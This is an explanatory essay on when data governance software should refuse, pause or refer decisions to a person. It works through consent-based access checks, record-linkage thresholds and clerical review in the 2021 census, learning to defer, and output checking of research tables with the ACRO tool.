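# When data governance tools should refuse, pause or refer a decision to a person

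## What it means for a data tool to refuse, pause or refer

Data governance consists of the rules and daily decisions about who may hold, link, see, share, change or delete data. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it broadly in its *Going Digital Guide to Data Governance Policy Making*, to include any technical, policy, regulatory or institutional arrangement that affects data between their creation and their deletion. Hospitals, statistical offices, banks and shops all do this work, and software now does a good part of it. Anyone who runs such software has to decide which tasks it may finish alone and when it should stop and leave the matter to a person.

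### Five everyday tasks

Classifying data means labelling it by content and sensitivity. Commercial scanners look for patterns such as names and phone numbers and treat every match as sensitive. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) object that sensitivity depends on context. For example, a hospital's coordinates may be harmless in one region but dangerous in a war zone. They had language models (AI systems that read and write text) detect the type of each column in a table, then reconsider it in light of the whole table. This method found 94% of the sensitive data, a measure called recall, compared with 63% for the commercial tools, but still left about six in a hundred sensitive columns unlabelled.

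Granting access means checking a request against the conditions attached to the data. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this, the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) of the Broad Institute, a US research centre. DUOS codes the uses that a consent form permits, and an algorithm checks whether the coded purpose of a request falls under them. A request for medical research matches a dataset open to general research, because medical research is coded as a subclass of general research. The algorithm only suggests a decision, and a committee makes it. The two agreed on all 51 requests compared, though a sample of that size is still compatible with disagreement in about one case in twenty.

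When an organisation links records, a tool compares names, birth dates and addresses across files and estimates which entries belong to the same person. Before the organisation releases a table or dataset, a tool checks whether the data could identify someone or cause other harm.

Deletion is harder than it looks because the tool needs a rule for how far to go. French regulators fined the online retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts but keeping the data. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for going too far, by passing deletion requests on to the websites that had published the material. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes both cases.

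### One request, three answers

Suppose an analyst asks a hospital's access tool for patient records to study kidney disease. The patients signed a form that permits research into diabetes. Diabetes often causes kidney disease, so the form neither clearly covers the study nor clearly excludes it. Such cases are ordinary. Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, point out that consent wording is sometimes ambiguous and that data access committees, the panels that rule on requests for research data, interpret it differently.

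The tool could simply grant access. It could also do one of three other things.

- **Refusal:** the tool declines to carry out the task and says so. The analyst receives a message that the consent terms do not cover kidney research, no records move, and the request closes. The message belongs to the definition. If the request vanished without a reply, the records would be just as safe, but the analyst could neither correct it nor contest the outcome.
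- **Suspension:** the tool, or a process it runs, pauses in a state from which it can resume or a person can undo it. The request stays open and the records stay locked until, say, the analyst supplies a fuller study plan.
- **Referral:** the tool passes the decision to a named person or role, with the information needed to decide. The chair of the access committee receives the request, the consent wording and the reason the two did not match, and makes the decision.

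A *hold* is the common name for all three when the tool itself starts them.

Some systems treat refusing, pausing and referring as separate outcomes. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) describes fixed rules for financial decisions. They decline a case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, defer one with a completeness score under 0.15, and escalate one worth over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. A similar division suits data tools, which should refuse when a rule already settles the request, pause when a fact is missing, and refer when the facts are known but a person needs to make a judgment. On that view, the tool should refer the kidney request, since the open question is how to read the form.

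In practice, holds often combine these types. The Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) is a platform for aid data run by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. When a contributor declares that a file contains personal data, HDX refuses the upload and displays a message. When a contributor declares microdata (records about individual people or households), HDX pauses the release and refers the decision to staff in one step, marking the dataset "under review" while they assess whether it could identify anyone.

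### Holds and stops

A *stop* is an interruption that a person or authority imposes on the tool. For example, a data steward might notice that the hospital's tool has been approving kidney studies on the diabetes form and block the tool, which would otherwise have continued.

Holds and stops are worth distinguishing because they fail for different reasons. A hold works even when nobody is watching, but only if the tool's rules identify the case. With a stop, a person can catch a case that met every rule and was still wrong, provided they see it in time and can reach the controls.

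A small experiment shows how a hold can fail. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that compared access requests with written policies and returned approval, denial or conditional approval. Five of the 14 test cases called for denial. The model denied two and conditionally approved the other three, including a vague request for broad customer data. When the team added fixed rules outside the model, such as automatic denial when a request states no purpose, all five were denied. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate error rates reliably, and the same team built both the rules and the test. But the model made these three mistakes with the policies in its input, so it would be unwise to rely only on a model's reading of a policy to trigger holds.

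*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop from a temporary intervention. An emergency stop shuts the system down, and it must be restarted before it can be used again. A temporary intervention lasts for a set time or a single case, while the system stays active in the background, ready to resume. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in trucks, which some drivers switch off when cars merge closely in front of them and then forget to switch on again. An intervention button would pause the assistant, restore it after a preset time and signal that it was back on.

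Herrmann adds that people avoid the emergency button because a restart is costly, so they let a bad process run or work around it. He argues this mostly from examples, but it applies readily to data. A steward who can pause approvals for the diabetes dataset alone, until the ethics office has read the form, will probably do so sooner than one who can only take the whole hospital's tool offline. If records are already leaving the hospital, a full shutdown is better.

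### In the loop and on the loop

Two common phrases describe a person's role in a tool's decisions. With a *human in the loop*, a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it. With a *human on the loop*, the tool acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. Writers use the phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define them by the person's causal role. They call a human in the loop constitutive, or a gate, because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. They call a human on the loop corrective, or a switch, because the process produces a decision anyway and the person can prevent or change it.

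A handy test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the committee chair is on holiday and the kidney request waits for her return, she is in the loop. Engineers call this arrangement an approval gate, a technical barrier that blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. If the records go out after 24 hours unless she objects, she is on the loop. A widely used scale of automation, published in 2000, lists these arrangements as levels 5 and 6, which treats the second as only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux think the person's role changes in kind between them, and that seems right for the patients whose records are at issue.

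One tool can use both arrangements for different decisions. The hospital might let its tool approve routine requests while a steward watches, and have it refer cases of unclear consent to the chair. Each referral puts a person in the loop for that decision.

A person on the loop may watch decisions live, review logs later or set limits in advance, but only live watching can change the decision at hand. A weekly audit might improve next week's approvals, but the analyst would already have the kidney data.

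A gate is not always safer than a switch. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop, because nothing would happen without the click, but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux see the same distinction in two EU rules. Article 22 of the GDPR, on decisions based solely on automated processing, appears to require a person in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight.

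### Four reasons to hold, and what people say against them

A tool can refer a decision to a person when it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a tool that approves a request automatically only when its risk score and its uncertainty both fall below set thresholds. Otherwise, a security analyst receives the plan, the risk assessment and the stated uncertainty. Where to set the thresholds depends on how the harm from an error compares with the effort of a review. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) gives some support for such a rule. It found that language models handling phone-app permissions matched the user's own choice 70.42% of the time and, in rare cases, chose less safely than the user.

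The main objection is that a tool can be wrong without detecting any uncertainty. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) gives the example of an invented rule that orders deletion under two conditions but doesn't specify whether both must hold or either is enough. If a programmer encodes one reading, the tool returns a firm answer every time, and nothing triggers a hold because the code no longer contains the ambiguity.

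**The action cannot be undone.** Users cannot retrieve data deleted from HDX, and OCHA purges it from backups after 60 days, or immediately if it is sensitive. Disclosure is just as hard to reverse, because the analyst still knows what she read after losing access to the records. The objection to waiting is that delay also does damage, and Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues count unjustifiably restrictive access, as well as overly permissive access, as a possible breach of research ethics.

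**The tool lacks authority.** A tool may be technically able to release a record without having the right to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats reading data and acting as separate permissions. It also distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and the agent's action. An agent is a program that carries out tasks through other software.

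*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how approval of a software change can become separate from the authority to make it. The person who approved a change used to hold the login needed to make it. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without approval.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), however, argues that anyone asked to approve thousands of agent actions a day will click by reflex, so organisations should use written policies to authorise actions in advance.

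**Someone must answer for the result.** An accountable person has the authority to decide the matter and the duty to answer for the outcome. Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues interviewed 17 members of data access committees, who hoped that automated support would cut their workload but named the degree of human oversight among the main barriers to adopting it. However, a person may sign off on a decision without exercising any judgement. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* warns of fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026), where software worked out what undocumented database columns meant, adding a human reviewer to an automated review sometimes lowered accuracy, although the test was small and the reviewer unpaid.

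Better tools weaken the argument from uncertainty, and the DUOS result already weakens it considerably for routine requests. But even a tool that agreed with the committee in every case would lack the committee's authority, unless someone gave it that authority and took responsibility for the consequences.

### What a complete hold needs

A hold has six parts. The table applies them to the kidney request.

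| Part | In the kidney request | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The stated purpose matches no coded consent term | The tool grants access |
| Safe state | The request stays open and the records stay locked | Data leave while the committee deliberates |
| Recipient with authority | The chair of the access committee | The case reaches someone who cannot decide it |
| Information passed on | Consent wording, purpose, records requested, reason for the mismatch | The chair guesses |
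| Time limit | Ten working days, then refusal | The request waits forever |
| Rule for resuming | Access opens only for the purpose and records the chair approved | The approval stretches to things nobody reviewed |

HDX shows most of these publicly. OCHA's *HDX Terms of Service* provides for language models to scan public datasets and for staff to do a manual review. While a file is under review, visitors can see its description but cannot download it, which is a well-chosen safe state. OCHA also sets the time limits. If a contributor does not respond for a month, OCHA makes the file private, and it deletes the file after another month without a response.

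That last step is unusual because, when the hold expires, it triggers an action that users cannot reverse. This is easier to defend on a sharing platform, where the contributor presumably keeps the original, than in a hospital archive. Al Mandalawi and colleagues chose a milder default. When their tool runs out of time, it denies the request and marks it for escalation.

The rule for resuming is easy to neglect because someone has already approved the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by giving the login for the irreversible action to a separate component, which checks the approval record before it acts. The record must show what evidence the reviewer saw, which version of the policy applied and which item the approval covers. They have tested the design only by reconstructing records from past workflows, so it is not yet known how well it would work in daily use. The principle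 still applies to the hospital. If the analyst adds a thousand patients to the request after the chair has approved it, the approval no longer counts and the request goes back to the chair.

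## Record matching: passing uncertain pairs to a clerk

Two files rarely describe the same person in exactly the same way, because people move house or change their surname, and clerks mistype birth dates. A tool that links the files can therefore make two kinds of error. If a hospital's tool joins the records of two different patients (a false link), a doctor may rely on the wrong patient's list of allergies. If it fails to join two records of one patient (a missed link), the doctor sees only part of that patient's history. In the 1960s, statisticians worked out when such a tool should leave the decision to a person, and the 2021 census of England and Wales still used their method.

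### Link, non-link or possible link

Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) describes a tool that compares two records field by field. It then declares the pair a link, declares it a non-link, or marks it as a possible link and refers it to a clerk.

The tool needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 for reasons such as typing errors and changes of address. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. It is about a half for sex and tiny for a full birth date.

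When a field agrees, it adds a match weight of log2(m/u) to the pair's score. When it disagrees, it adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing. Because the weights are logarithms, the tool can sum them across fields, and with base 2 each extra point doubles the odds that the records match. Agreement on a rare surname adds more than agreement on a common one, because it is less likely to happen by chance.

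The tool links every pair that scores above an upper threshold, rejects every pair below a lower one and refers the rest to a clerk. To set the thresholds, the organisation first decides what share of non-matching pairs it will tolerate being wrongly linked, and what share of matching pairs it will tolerate being wrongly rejected. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, at those error rates, their rule refers as few pairs as possible. The review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) repeats this result.

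Fellegi and Sunter wanted few referrals because clerks are expensive, and they doubted that a linkage process would be useful if it referred a large share of its pairs. The 1992 US Census of Agriculture supports their point about expense. The U.S. Census Bureau cut clerical review from 75 clerks working for three months to 6,500 hours, probably a sixth of the earlier effort if those clerks worked full time. Duplicates in the final file also fell, from 10% five years earlier to 2%.

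### One pair, worked through

Suppose the hospital is looking for a patient in a register of 100,000 entries, exactly one of which is that patient's. Before the tool compares anything, the odds that a given entry is the right one are 1 to 99,999. The tool then finds an entry with the same name and birth date but a different postcode.

| Field | Result | m | u | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
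| First name | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 |
| Surname | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Birth date | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 |
| Postcode | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.2 | −2.3 |

The weights add up to 19.6, so the evidence multiplies the starting odds by about 773,000. This gives odds of 7.7 to 1, or a match probability of about 0.89.

The probability is no higher, even though the name and birth date agree, because the register holds 99,999 entries for other people. About 2 searches in 100 will turn up a stranger with the same name and birth date but a different postcode. The right entry shows this pattern in about 15 searches in 100, since people move and registers go out of date. The ratio of 15 to 2 gives roughly the odds above. If the postcode had agreed, the probability would have been 0.9998.

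### What a review is worth

Someone still has to choose the thresholds. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes this as a subjective process in which people inspect sample pairs or compare measures of linkage quality at different thresholds. Assigning a penalty to each outcome makes the choice easier to defend.

The standard reference, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer. With this "reject option", as engineers call it, the classifier gives no answer when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from a review. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats Chow's rule as optimal.

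Say that a false link costs the hospital 50, a missed link 10 and a review 2. For a pair with match probability p, the expected costs are:

- linking: 50 × (1 − p)
- rejecting: 10 × p
- referring: 2, if the clerk is always right

Referring has a lower expected cost than rejecting when p is above 2/10, or 0.20, and a lower expected cost than linking when p is below 1 − 2/50, or 0.96. The tool should therefore refer every pair between these limits. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) derives the same two limits for linkage, provided that every kind of false link costs the same. The tool needs much stronger evidence to link than to reject because a false link costs five times as much as a missed one.

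For the worked pair, linking costs 5.7, rejecting 8.9 and referring 2. Without a clerk, the tool would have to link the pair, since that costs less than rejecting it, and would be wrong about one time in nine. The referral band also depends on the cost of a review. If a review costs more than 8.3, the band disappears and the tool should decide every pair itself.

Now suppose the clerk is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the records match. Referring the pair then costs 2 for the review plus a tenth of 5.7 and a tenth of 8.9, or about 3.5, which is still well below 5.7. But the band for referral shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.93, so the tool should itself decide many pairs that it would have sent to a perfect clerk. If the clerk would get this pair wrong more than about a quarter of the time, referring it would not be worthwhile.

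A cost rule for linkage is older than Chow's paper. In 1968 Tepping, in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, worked one out for a magazine publisher that had to match incoming orders to its list of subscribers. The publisher's staff put the cost of a false link at $6.01 and that of a missed link at $2.59. Besides simple referral, Tepping allowed the office to treat a pair as a link or a non-link provisionally while it looked for more information.

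On those costs, the office should settle pairs above 0.92 or below 0.19 at once and treat those in between provisionally. Doing nothing until more information arrived was never the cheapest choice. For a sample of about 10,000 orders, Tepping estimated that the new rule would cut the cost from $1,800 to about $950, though the costs were tentative and the true matches were decided by judgement.

A magazine can link two records provisionally, because if the link is wrong it can apologise and send the missing issue. A provisional link is riskier in a hospital, where a doctor may act on the merged record before anyone separates it. The safe default there is to keep the records apart and show the doctor that a possible match exists.

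### When the clerk is the weaker judge

The 10% figure assumes that the clerk finds every pair equally hard. But a clerk may be quick and accurate with familiar names and poor with names from another naming tradition. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer that takes this into account. The tool uses past cases to learn where the human reviewer does well or badly and where its own answers are unreliable.

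Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected error is the same for every case.

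In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a simple form of the rule for when all errors are equally serious. The tool should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the tool to be right about the case. To train such a tool, they add "defer" to the list of possible answers. Each training example needs the case itself, the correct answer and the expert's answer.

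They also explain why the tool should learn to answer and to defer at the same time. If cases fall into two groups and an expert judges the larger group perfectly, a simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may suit neither. A model that can defer during training can leave the larger group to the expert and become good at the smaller one.

The method can reverse the earlier advice for the hospital. If the clerk misjudges 30% of pairs with unfamiliar names, referring the pair in the worked example has an expected loss of about 6.4, and the tool should link the two records without asking the clerk.

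One reason for caution before a hospital does this is the limited data on real decisions. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated the experts in their chest X-ray test. In record matching, the clerk's decision also often serves as the correct answer, so a tool trained on such records can't learn where the clerk goes wrong. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for the related problems of handling missing expert answers and controlling how work is divided.

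Deferral also affects the patients whose records are being matched. Madras and colleagues reason that a less biased model should defer less often on a group that the reviewer treats unfairly. That is right for accuracy, but it means that patients with unfamiliar names get less human attention than everyone else, while the clerk gets no better at matching their records. Finding a second clerk who knows the names would often be better. The tool should still refer any merge that hospital policy reserves for a person.

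### Fifty clerks and a census

After the 2021 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a separate survey to estimate how many people the census had missed. Its 2022 paper *Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales* describes how it matched the survey records to the census records. Accuracy mattered because a missed link looks like a person the census failed to count. The ONS set targets for at least 99.90% of the links to be correct (precision) and for the links to include at least 99.75% of the true matches (recall).

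The tool first applied 35 fixed rules to the records of individuals. One rule required two records to share the same first name, surname, birth date, sex and postcode. Three of the rules produced too many false links, so every match they found went to a clerk. Any record that matched more than one other record also went to a clerk.

The tool then scored pairs by Fellegi and Sunter's method. It discarded those below a threshold unless a fixed rule had already matched them. If a pair scored above the threshold and no fixed rule had matched it, the tool sent it to a clerk, however high the score, because even the highest-scoring candidates included a few wrong matches. The UK Statistics Authority's plan for the operation, *EAP163 Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census* (2021), had listed automatic matching by score as one of the methods, but the tool never made a new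 link on score alone. This is more cautious than the 1969 theory requires.

Fifty clerks did the work in about four weeks. Each pair got two decisions, and if they disagreed, it went back for a third. Clerks could see the rest of the household and, where one existed, an image of the paper form. Expert matchers rechecked about 15% of the clerks' matches.

Clerks made 22,527 of the 448,386 links between individuals, or 5%, and rejected other pairs. To estimate errors, ONS staff rechecked samples of the links. They found one false link among 20,000 automatic ones and 13 among 2,000 made by clerks, a rate of about 0.65%. By that estimate, clerks made almost nine in ten of the false links. Clerks got the pairs that the tool couldn't settle, so this doesn't show that they were worse than the tool.

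Precision and recall were both 99.96%. People both made and checked the links, so they could have missed the same errors twice. A further check avoided most of this problem by linking part of the data through National Health Service numbers. It found 5,528 matches, of which the original work had missed only three.

The software could not have met the targets alone. Improved automatic methods found 90% of the true matches in data from the 2011 census, compared with 70% for the methods used at the time. Lowering the threshold increased the number of matches found but reduced precision below its target.

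Reviewing each pair two or three times isn't always worth the money. If the hospital's clerks each erred 10% of the time, independently of one another, the same procedure would reduce the error rate to 2.8% but raise the cost of referring the example pair from 3.5 to 4.8. The extra reviews would be worth it only if mistakes cost a little over twice as much as in the example. Mistakes plausibly do cost that much in a census that governments rely on for ten years.

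An office that needs only a total can review fewer pairs. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) describes how statisticians estimated the number of people counted twice in 2011. Software searched for possible duplicates, and clerks reviewed a sample of them. A hospital can't rely on a sample in this way because it needs the right answer for each patient.

### When the probabilities are wrong

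All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 89 in a hundred pairs scored at 0.89 turn out to be matches. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

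However, the tool only has to place the probability on the correct side of each limit, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the hospital's tool scored the pair in the worked example at 0.75 or 0.93, it would still correctly refer the pair to a perfect clerk. An error matters when it moves a pair across a limit. If the tool scored the same pair at 0.97, it would link the records without notifying anyone.

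Some of these errors come from how statisticians estimate m and u. They seldom have files with known matches, so they often have a statistical model sort the pairs into two clusters and treat one cluster as the matches. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* warns that the model finds two clusters even when the files have nobody in common.

Another is the assumption that fields agree or disagree independently. Twins are an exception because they share a surname, a birth date and usually a postcode. With the values in the table, twins with different first names get a match probability of 0.93, which is just low enough for a referral. But if the hospital hasn't yet recorded their first names, that field adds nothing, the probability rises to 0.99, and the tool merges the two children's records. Fellegi and Sunter warned that the weights lose their meaning as probabilities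 when the assumption fails. They believed that linkage would still work well if the files held enough identifying information, but newborns' records hold little.

Comparing one pair at a time can also mislead the clerk. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* gives the example of a John Doe, born in 1990, whose record might match those of John H., John M. or John G. Doe, all born the same year. A clerk who sees only the John H. Doe record might well approve the match, so the referral should include all three candidates.

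Some mistakes never reach a clerk. If a patient has moved and two offices spelled their first name differently, the match probability is only about 0.02, even when the surname and birth date agree, so the tool rejects the true match without a referral. In large files, the tool may not compare the two records at all, because it usually saves computing time by comparing only records that share something such as a postcode. In effect, it rejects all other pairs.

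People who move often, or whose names officials spell in several ways, will suffer most from this. There is some evidence from the census, where a larger share of the clerks' matches than of the automatic ones came from areas where people are hard to count. The pattern for ethnicity was similar. The ONS concludes that there would have been substantial bias without the clerks, so the referrals made the result fairer as well as more accurate.

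That is a good argument for referral, but a low overall error rate doesn't prove that the remaining errors are spread evenly across groups. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) notes that a system can be accurate on average and still systematically disadvantage particular groups. He adds that error estimates for small groups are so unstable that an audit may raise false alarms or miss real differences. The 13 false links in the clerks' sample are far too few to compare ethnic groups.

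Some researchers prefer to avoid the middle category of uncertain pairs. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) calls leaving pairs unclassified "often an undesirable property", which is an understandable view for anyone who needs a finished file and has no clerks. A hospital has less reason to avoid the category, since the uncertain pairs are patients' records. It should also have clerks check a sample of the pairs that the tool linked or rejected by itself, with extra cases from small groups, because mistakes such as linking twins or rejecting a match for a patient who moved will never appear among the referrals.

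## Research data: refusing to release results that could identify people

In the UK, researchers usually study linked hospital records inside a trusted research environment, a closed computer system where approved analysts can work on confidential data but can't copy anything out themselves. Only results, such as tables, charts and statistical models, can leave the system, and staff first check each one in a process called output checking.

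Two members of staff typically check each result, according to the *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) from SACRO, a UK project to automate part of this work. One check should take minutes, but some facilities receive so many requests that they need ten days to clear them. The ONS runs one of the largest environments, with more than 800 projects.

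### How a table gives someone away

Suppose the access committee approved the kidney study, and the analyst now wants to publish how many of her patients carry hepatitis B.

| Home | Hepatitis B | No hepatitis B |
|---|---|---|
| East district | 15 | 120 |
| Harbour district | 12 | 96 |
| Mill village | 4 | 0 |

Although the table contains no names, it shows that all four patients from the village have the virus, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there took part in the study can work out the neighbour's diagnosis. Statisticians call this class disclosure, and it would also happen with 40 patients in the cell.

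The analyst therefore leaves the village out. Later in her paper, though, she gives the totals for the whole study.

| | Hepatitis B | No hepatitis B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 31 | 216 |

A reader can recover the missing row by subtracting the two districts from the totals: 31 − 27 = 4 and 216 − 216 = 0. This is called differencing, and it requires both tables.

Two averages can reveal one person's exact figure if the groups they cover differ only by that person. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) gives the example of a village of 16 people with mean earnings of £49,125. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each mean by its number of people and subtracting the smaller total from the larger shows that the missing person earned £300,000.

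### What ACRO tests

The SACRO project built a free tool that runs a first check on each result. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool combines a package called ACRO, which runs while the analyst works, with a viewer for the people who check the results. The analyst puts "acro" in front of her usual command. ACRO then produces the table or model, tests it against the underlying records and shows her the result and any problems.

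| Test | Default requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | At least 10 contributors in each cell | Singling out someone in a small group |
| Dominance (NK rule) | The two largest contributions make up less than 90% of the total | A total that mostly reflects one or two people |
| Dominance (p% rule) | The contributions outside the top three add up to at least 10% of the largest | A close estimate of the largest contribution |
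| Residual degrees of freedom | At least 10 | A model that is really a formula for a few people |

A count of one may identify a person, and with a count of two, either person may be able to work out something about the other. Three is safe if nobody colludes, so it is the textbook minimum, which the four villagers would meet. Ritchie notes that most organisations now choose 5 or 10, to leave a margin for error and because larger groups are less likely to differ by exactly one person. This threshold is largely a matter of preference, whereas the limits for referring uncertain record matches can be derived from costs.

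The dominance tests catch cells that hold enough people but mostly reflect one of them. For example, treating 12 patients on a ward might cost £1 million: £900,000 for one patient, £40,000 for another and £6,000 for each of the other ten. If the hospital publishes the average and the number of patients, readers can calculate the total. The patient who cost £40,000 could subtract her own bill and conclude that the largest was at most £960,000, which is within 7% of the actual figure. The cell passes the count test but fails both dominance tests. Nobody could detect this from the average alone, so ACRO has to run while the records are still available.

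Residual degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of observations minus the number of quantities a model estimates. A model with four coefficients and 14 patients has 10, which is just enough. With five patients it has one, and the model fits their data almost exactly. Someone who knew a patient's age, weight and dose could then calculate the test result the analyst was studying.

ACRO also bars maximum and minimum values from tables and treats a zero as disclosive by default. The village row therefore fails because of both the 4 and the 0.

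Writing separate rules for every statistic would be impractical, so Ritchie sorts statistics into 14 groups by their disclosure risks. Pie charts and histograms belong with frequency tables, for example, because they all show counts. Regression coefficients need little checking because it is almost never possible to identify a person from them in genuine research.

ACRO marks each result as pass, fail or review. For instance, it marks a table for review if it contains negative values, because the tests aren't well defined for them. A pass means that the result has cleared the minimum checks that staff would otherwise have done by hand, but it doesn't certify that the result is safe.

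### From a failed test to a decision

ACRO can blank out failing cells or hide a whole histogram, but this feature is off by default. Leaving it off is less of a concern because the analyst can already see the confidential records. The main protection is that results stay inside the environment until a person approves their release.

When the analyst finishes, she runs a closing command. If a result failed and she still wants it, ACRO prompts her to request an exception and give a reason. The software does not judge the reason. In the demonstration by Preen and colleagues, it accepts "Trust me, I'm a professor!" and files it with the failed table. ACRO then saves the results, the outcome of every test and the analyst's reasons in a folder for the checker.

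The checker opens the folder in the viewer, which shows failing cells in red. Pointing at a cell shows which test it failed. The viewer also displays the analyst's comments, her request for an exception, ACRO's recommendation and the thresholds in force. The thresholds are worth checking because the command that starts a session can load a different settings file. The checker approves or rejects each result and can overrule ACRO. The viewer then packages only the approved results for release.

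Ritchie recommends an order for the checker's questions. A checker who doesn't understand a result should first ask the analyst or a colleague. If the result meets the rules of thumb, the checker can release it. If it doesn't, the checker asks whether the exception matters, for example because a journal requested the table, and only then whether the table could identify anyone. The question of importance comes first because checkers have little time and shouldn't spend it on an analyst who simply didn't tidy up her tables.

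Some cases go to a more senior person. For example, a table might show that none of the children on free school meals had their own computer. Publishing it would reveal something about every child in the group but could also change policy, and an ordinary checker may lack the authority to weigh the privacy risk against the public benefit.

ACRO can flag a table or blank a cell automatically, but only a person can release a table that fails its checks. This division is sensible because wrongly releasing a table can do much more harm than wrongly withholding one. An overly strict check means the analyst loses time and has to explain her request, whereas a mistaken exception could publish a patient's diagnosis. The written reason also gives a later reviewer something to examine if the decision proves wrong.

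### Rules or a conversation

Some research environments use rules-based checking, which treats a threshold as a hard limit. If a table fails the test, the analyst must change it or do without it. Under principles-based checking, the threshold is a rule of thumb, and the analyst can ask for an exception if the result discloses nothing, the detail matters to her research and she rarely makes such requests.

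Fixed rules treat every researcher alike and need little expert judgement, and a computer can apply them unattended. DataSHIELD, a system for analysing data held in several places, uses them to avoid human checking, and its users never see the underlying records. Fixed rules also protect checkers from pressure. If nobody could bend the rules, Ritchie's guide would not need to warn checkers against being lenient with researchers they trust, or advise researchers on what to do when a client wants results faster.

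A hard limit is difficult to set because it has to protect people and still permit useful research. Preen and colleagues give the example of a table in which nobody born without a certain organ has cancer of that organ. A rule against zeros would block the table, although readers learn nothing from the zero. DataSHIELD is too lenient, since it doesn't suppress zeros at all and allows maximum and minimum values that standard practice forbids.

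Allowing exceptions makes a stricter threshold possible, because a researcher with a good case can still get her table released. The checker can also argue for more protection than the rule of thumb requires. The village table would need that extra protection even if its first cell had 40 patients, because the count would pass the threshold and only the zero would show the problem.

The principles-based approach requires skill and time from both staff and researchers. Ritchie adds that many organisations claim to have hard rules but relax them now and then, which can combine the inefficiency of rules with the uncertainty of principles. The principles-based approach seems better for varied research, if the environment trains its staff and researchers. Fixed rules make more sense for an office that produces the same tables every month.

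Ritchie differs somewhat from Preen and colleagues on who bears the burden of proof. Ritchie wants checkers to assume that a result is safe and then look for a plausible chain of events that would identify someone, because nobody can rule out every imaginable risk. Preen and colleagues expect the researcher to show that a risky result discloses nothing. Once a table has failed a test, the second approach is safer, because a hurried checker may not think of the neighbour in the village who could recognise someone.

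### Two passes that add up to a disclosure

If the analyst leaves the village out of her first table, every remaining number in both tables is above 10, so both pass. As of version 0.4.7, ACRO tests each result as the analyst produces it and doesn't compare results with each other. Preen and colleagues explain that comparing them later would require finding the other relevant results and knowing much more about how she made them. In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues call differencing a major problem for every environment, with no satisfactory solution at present.

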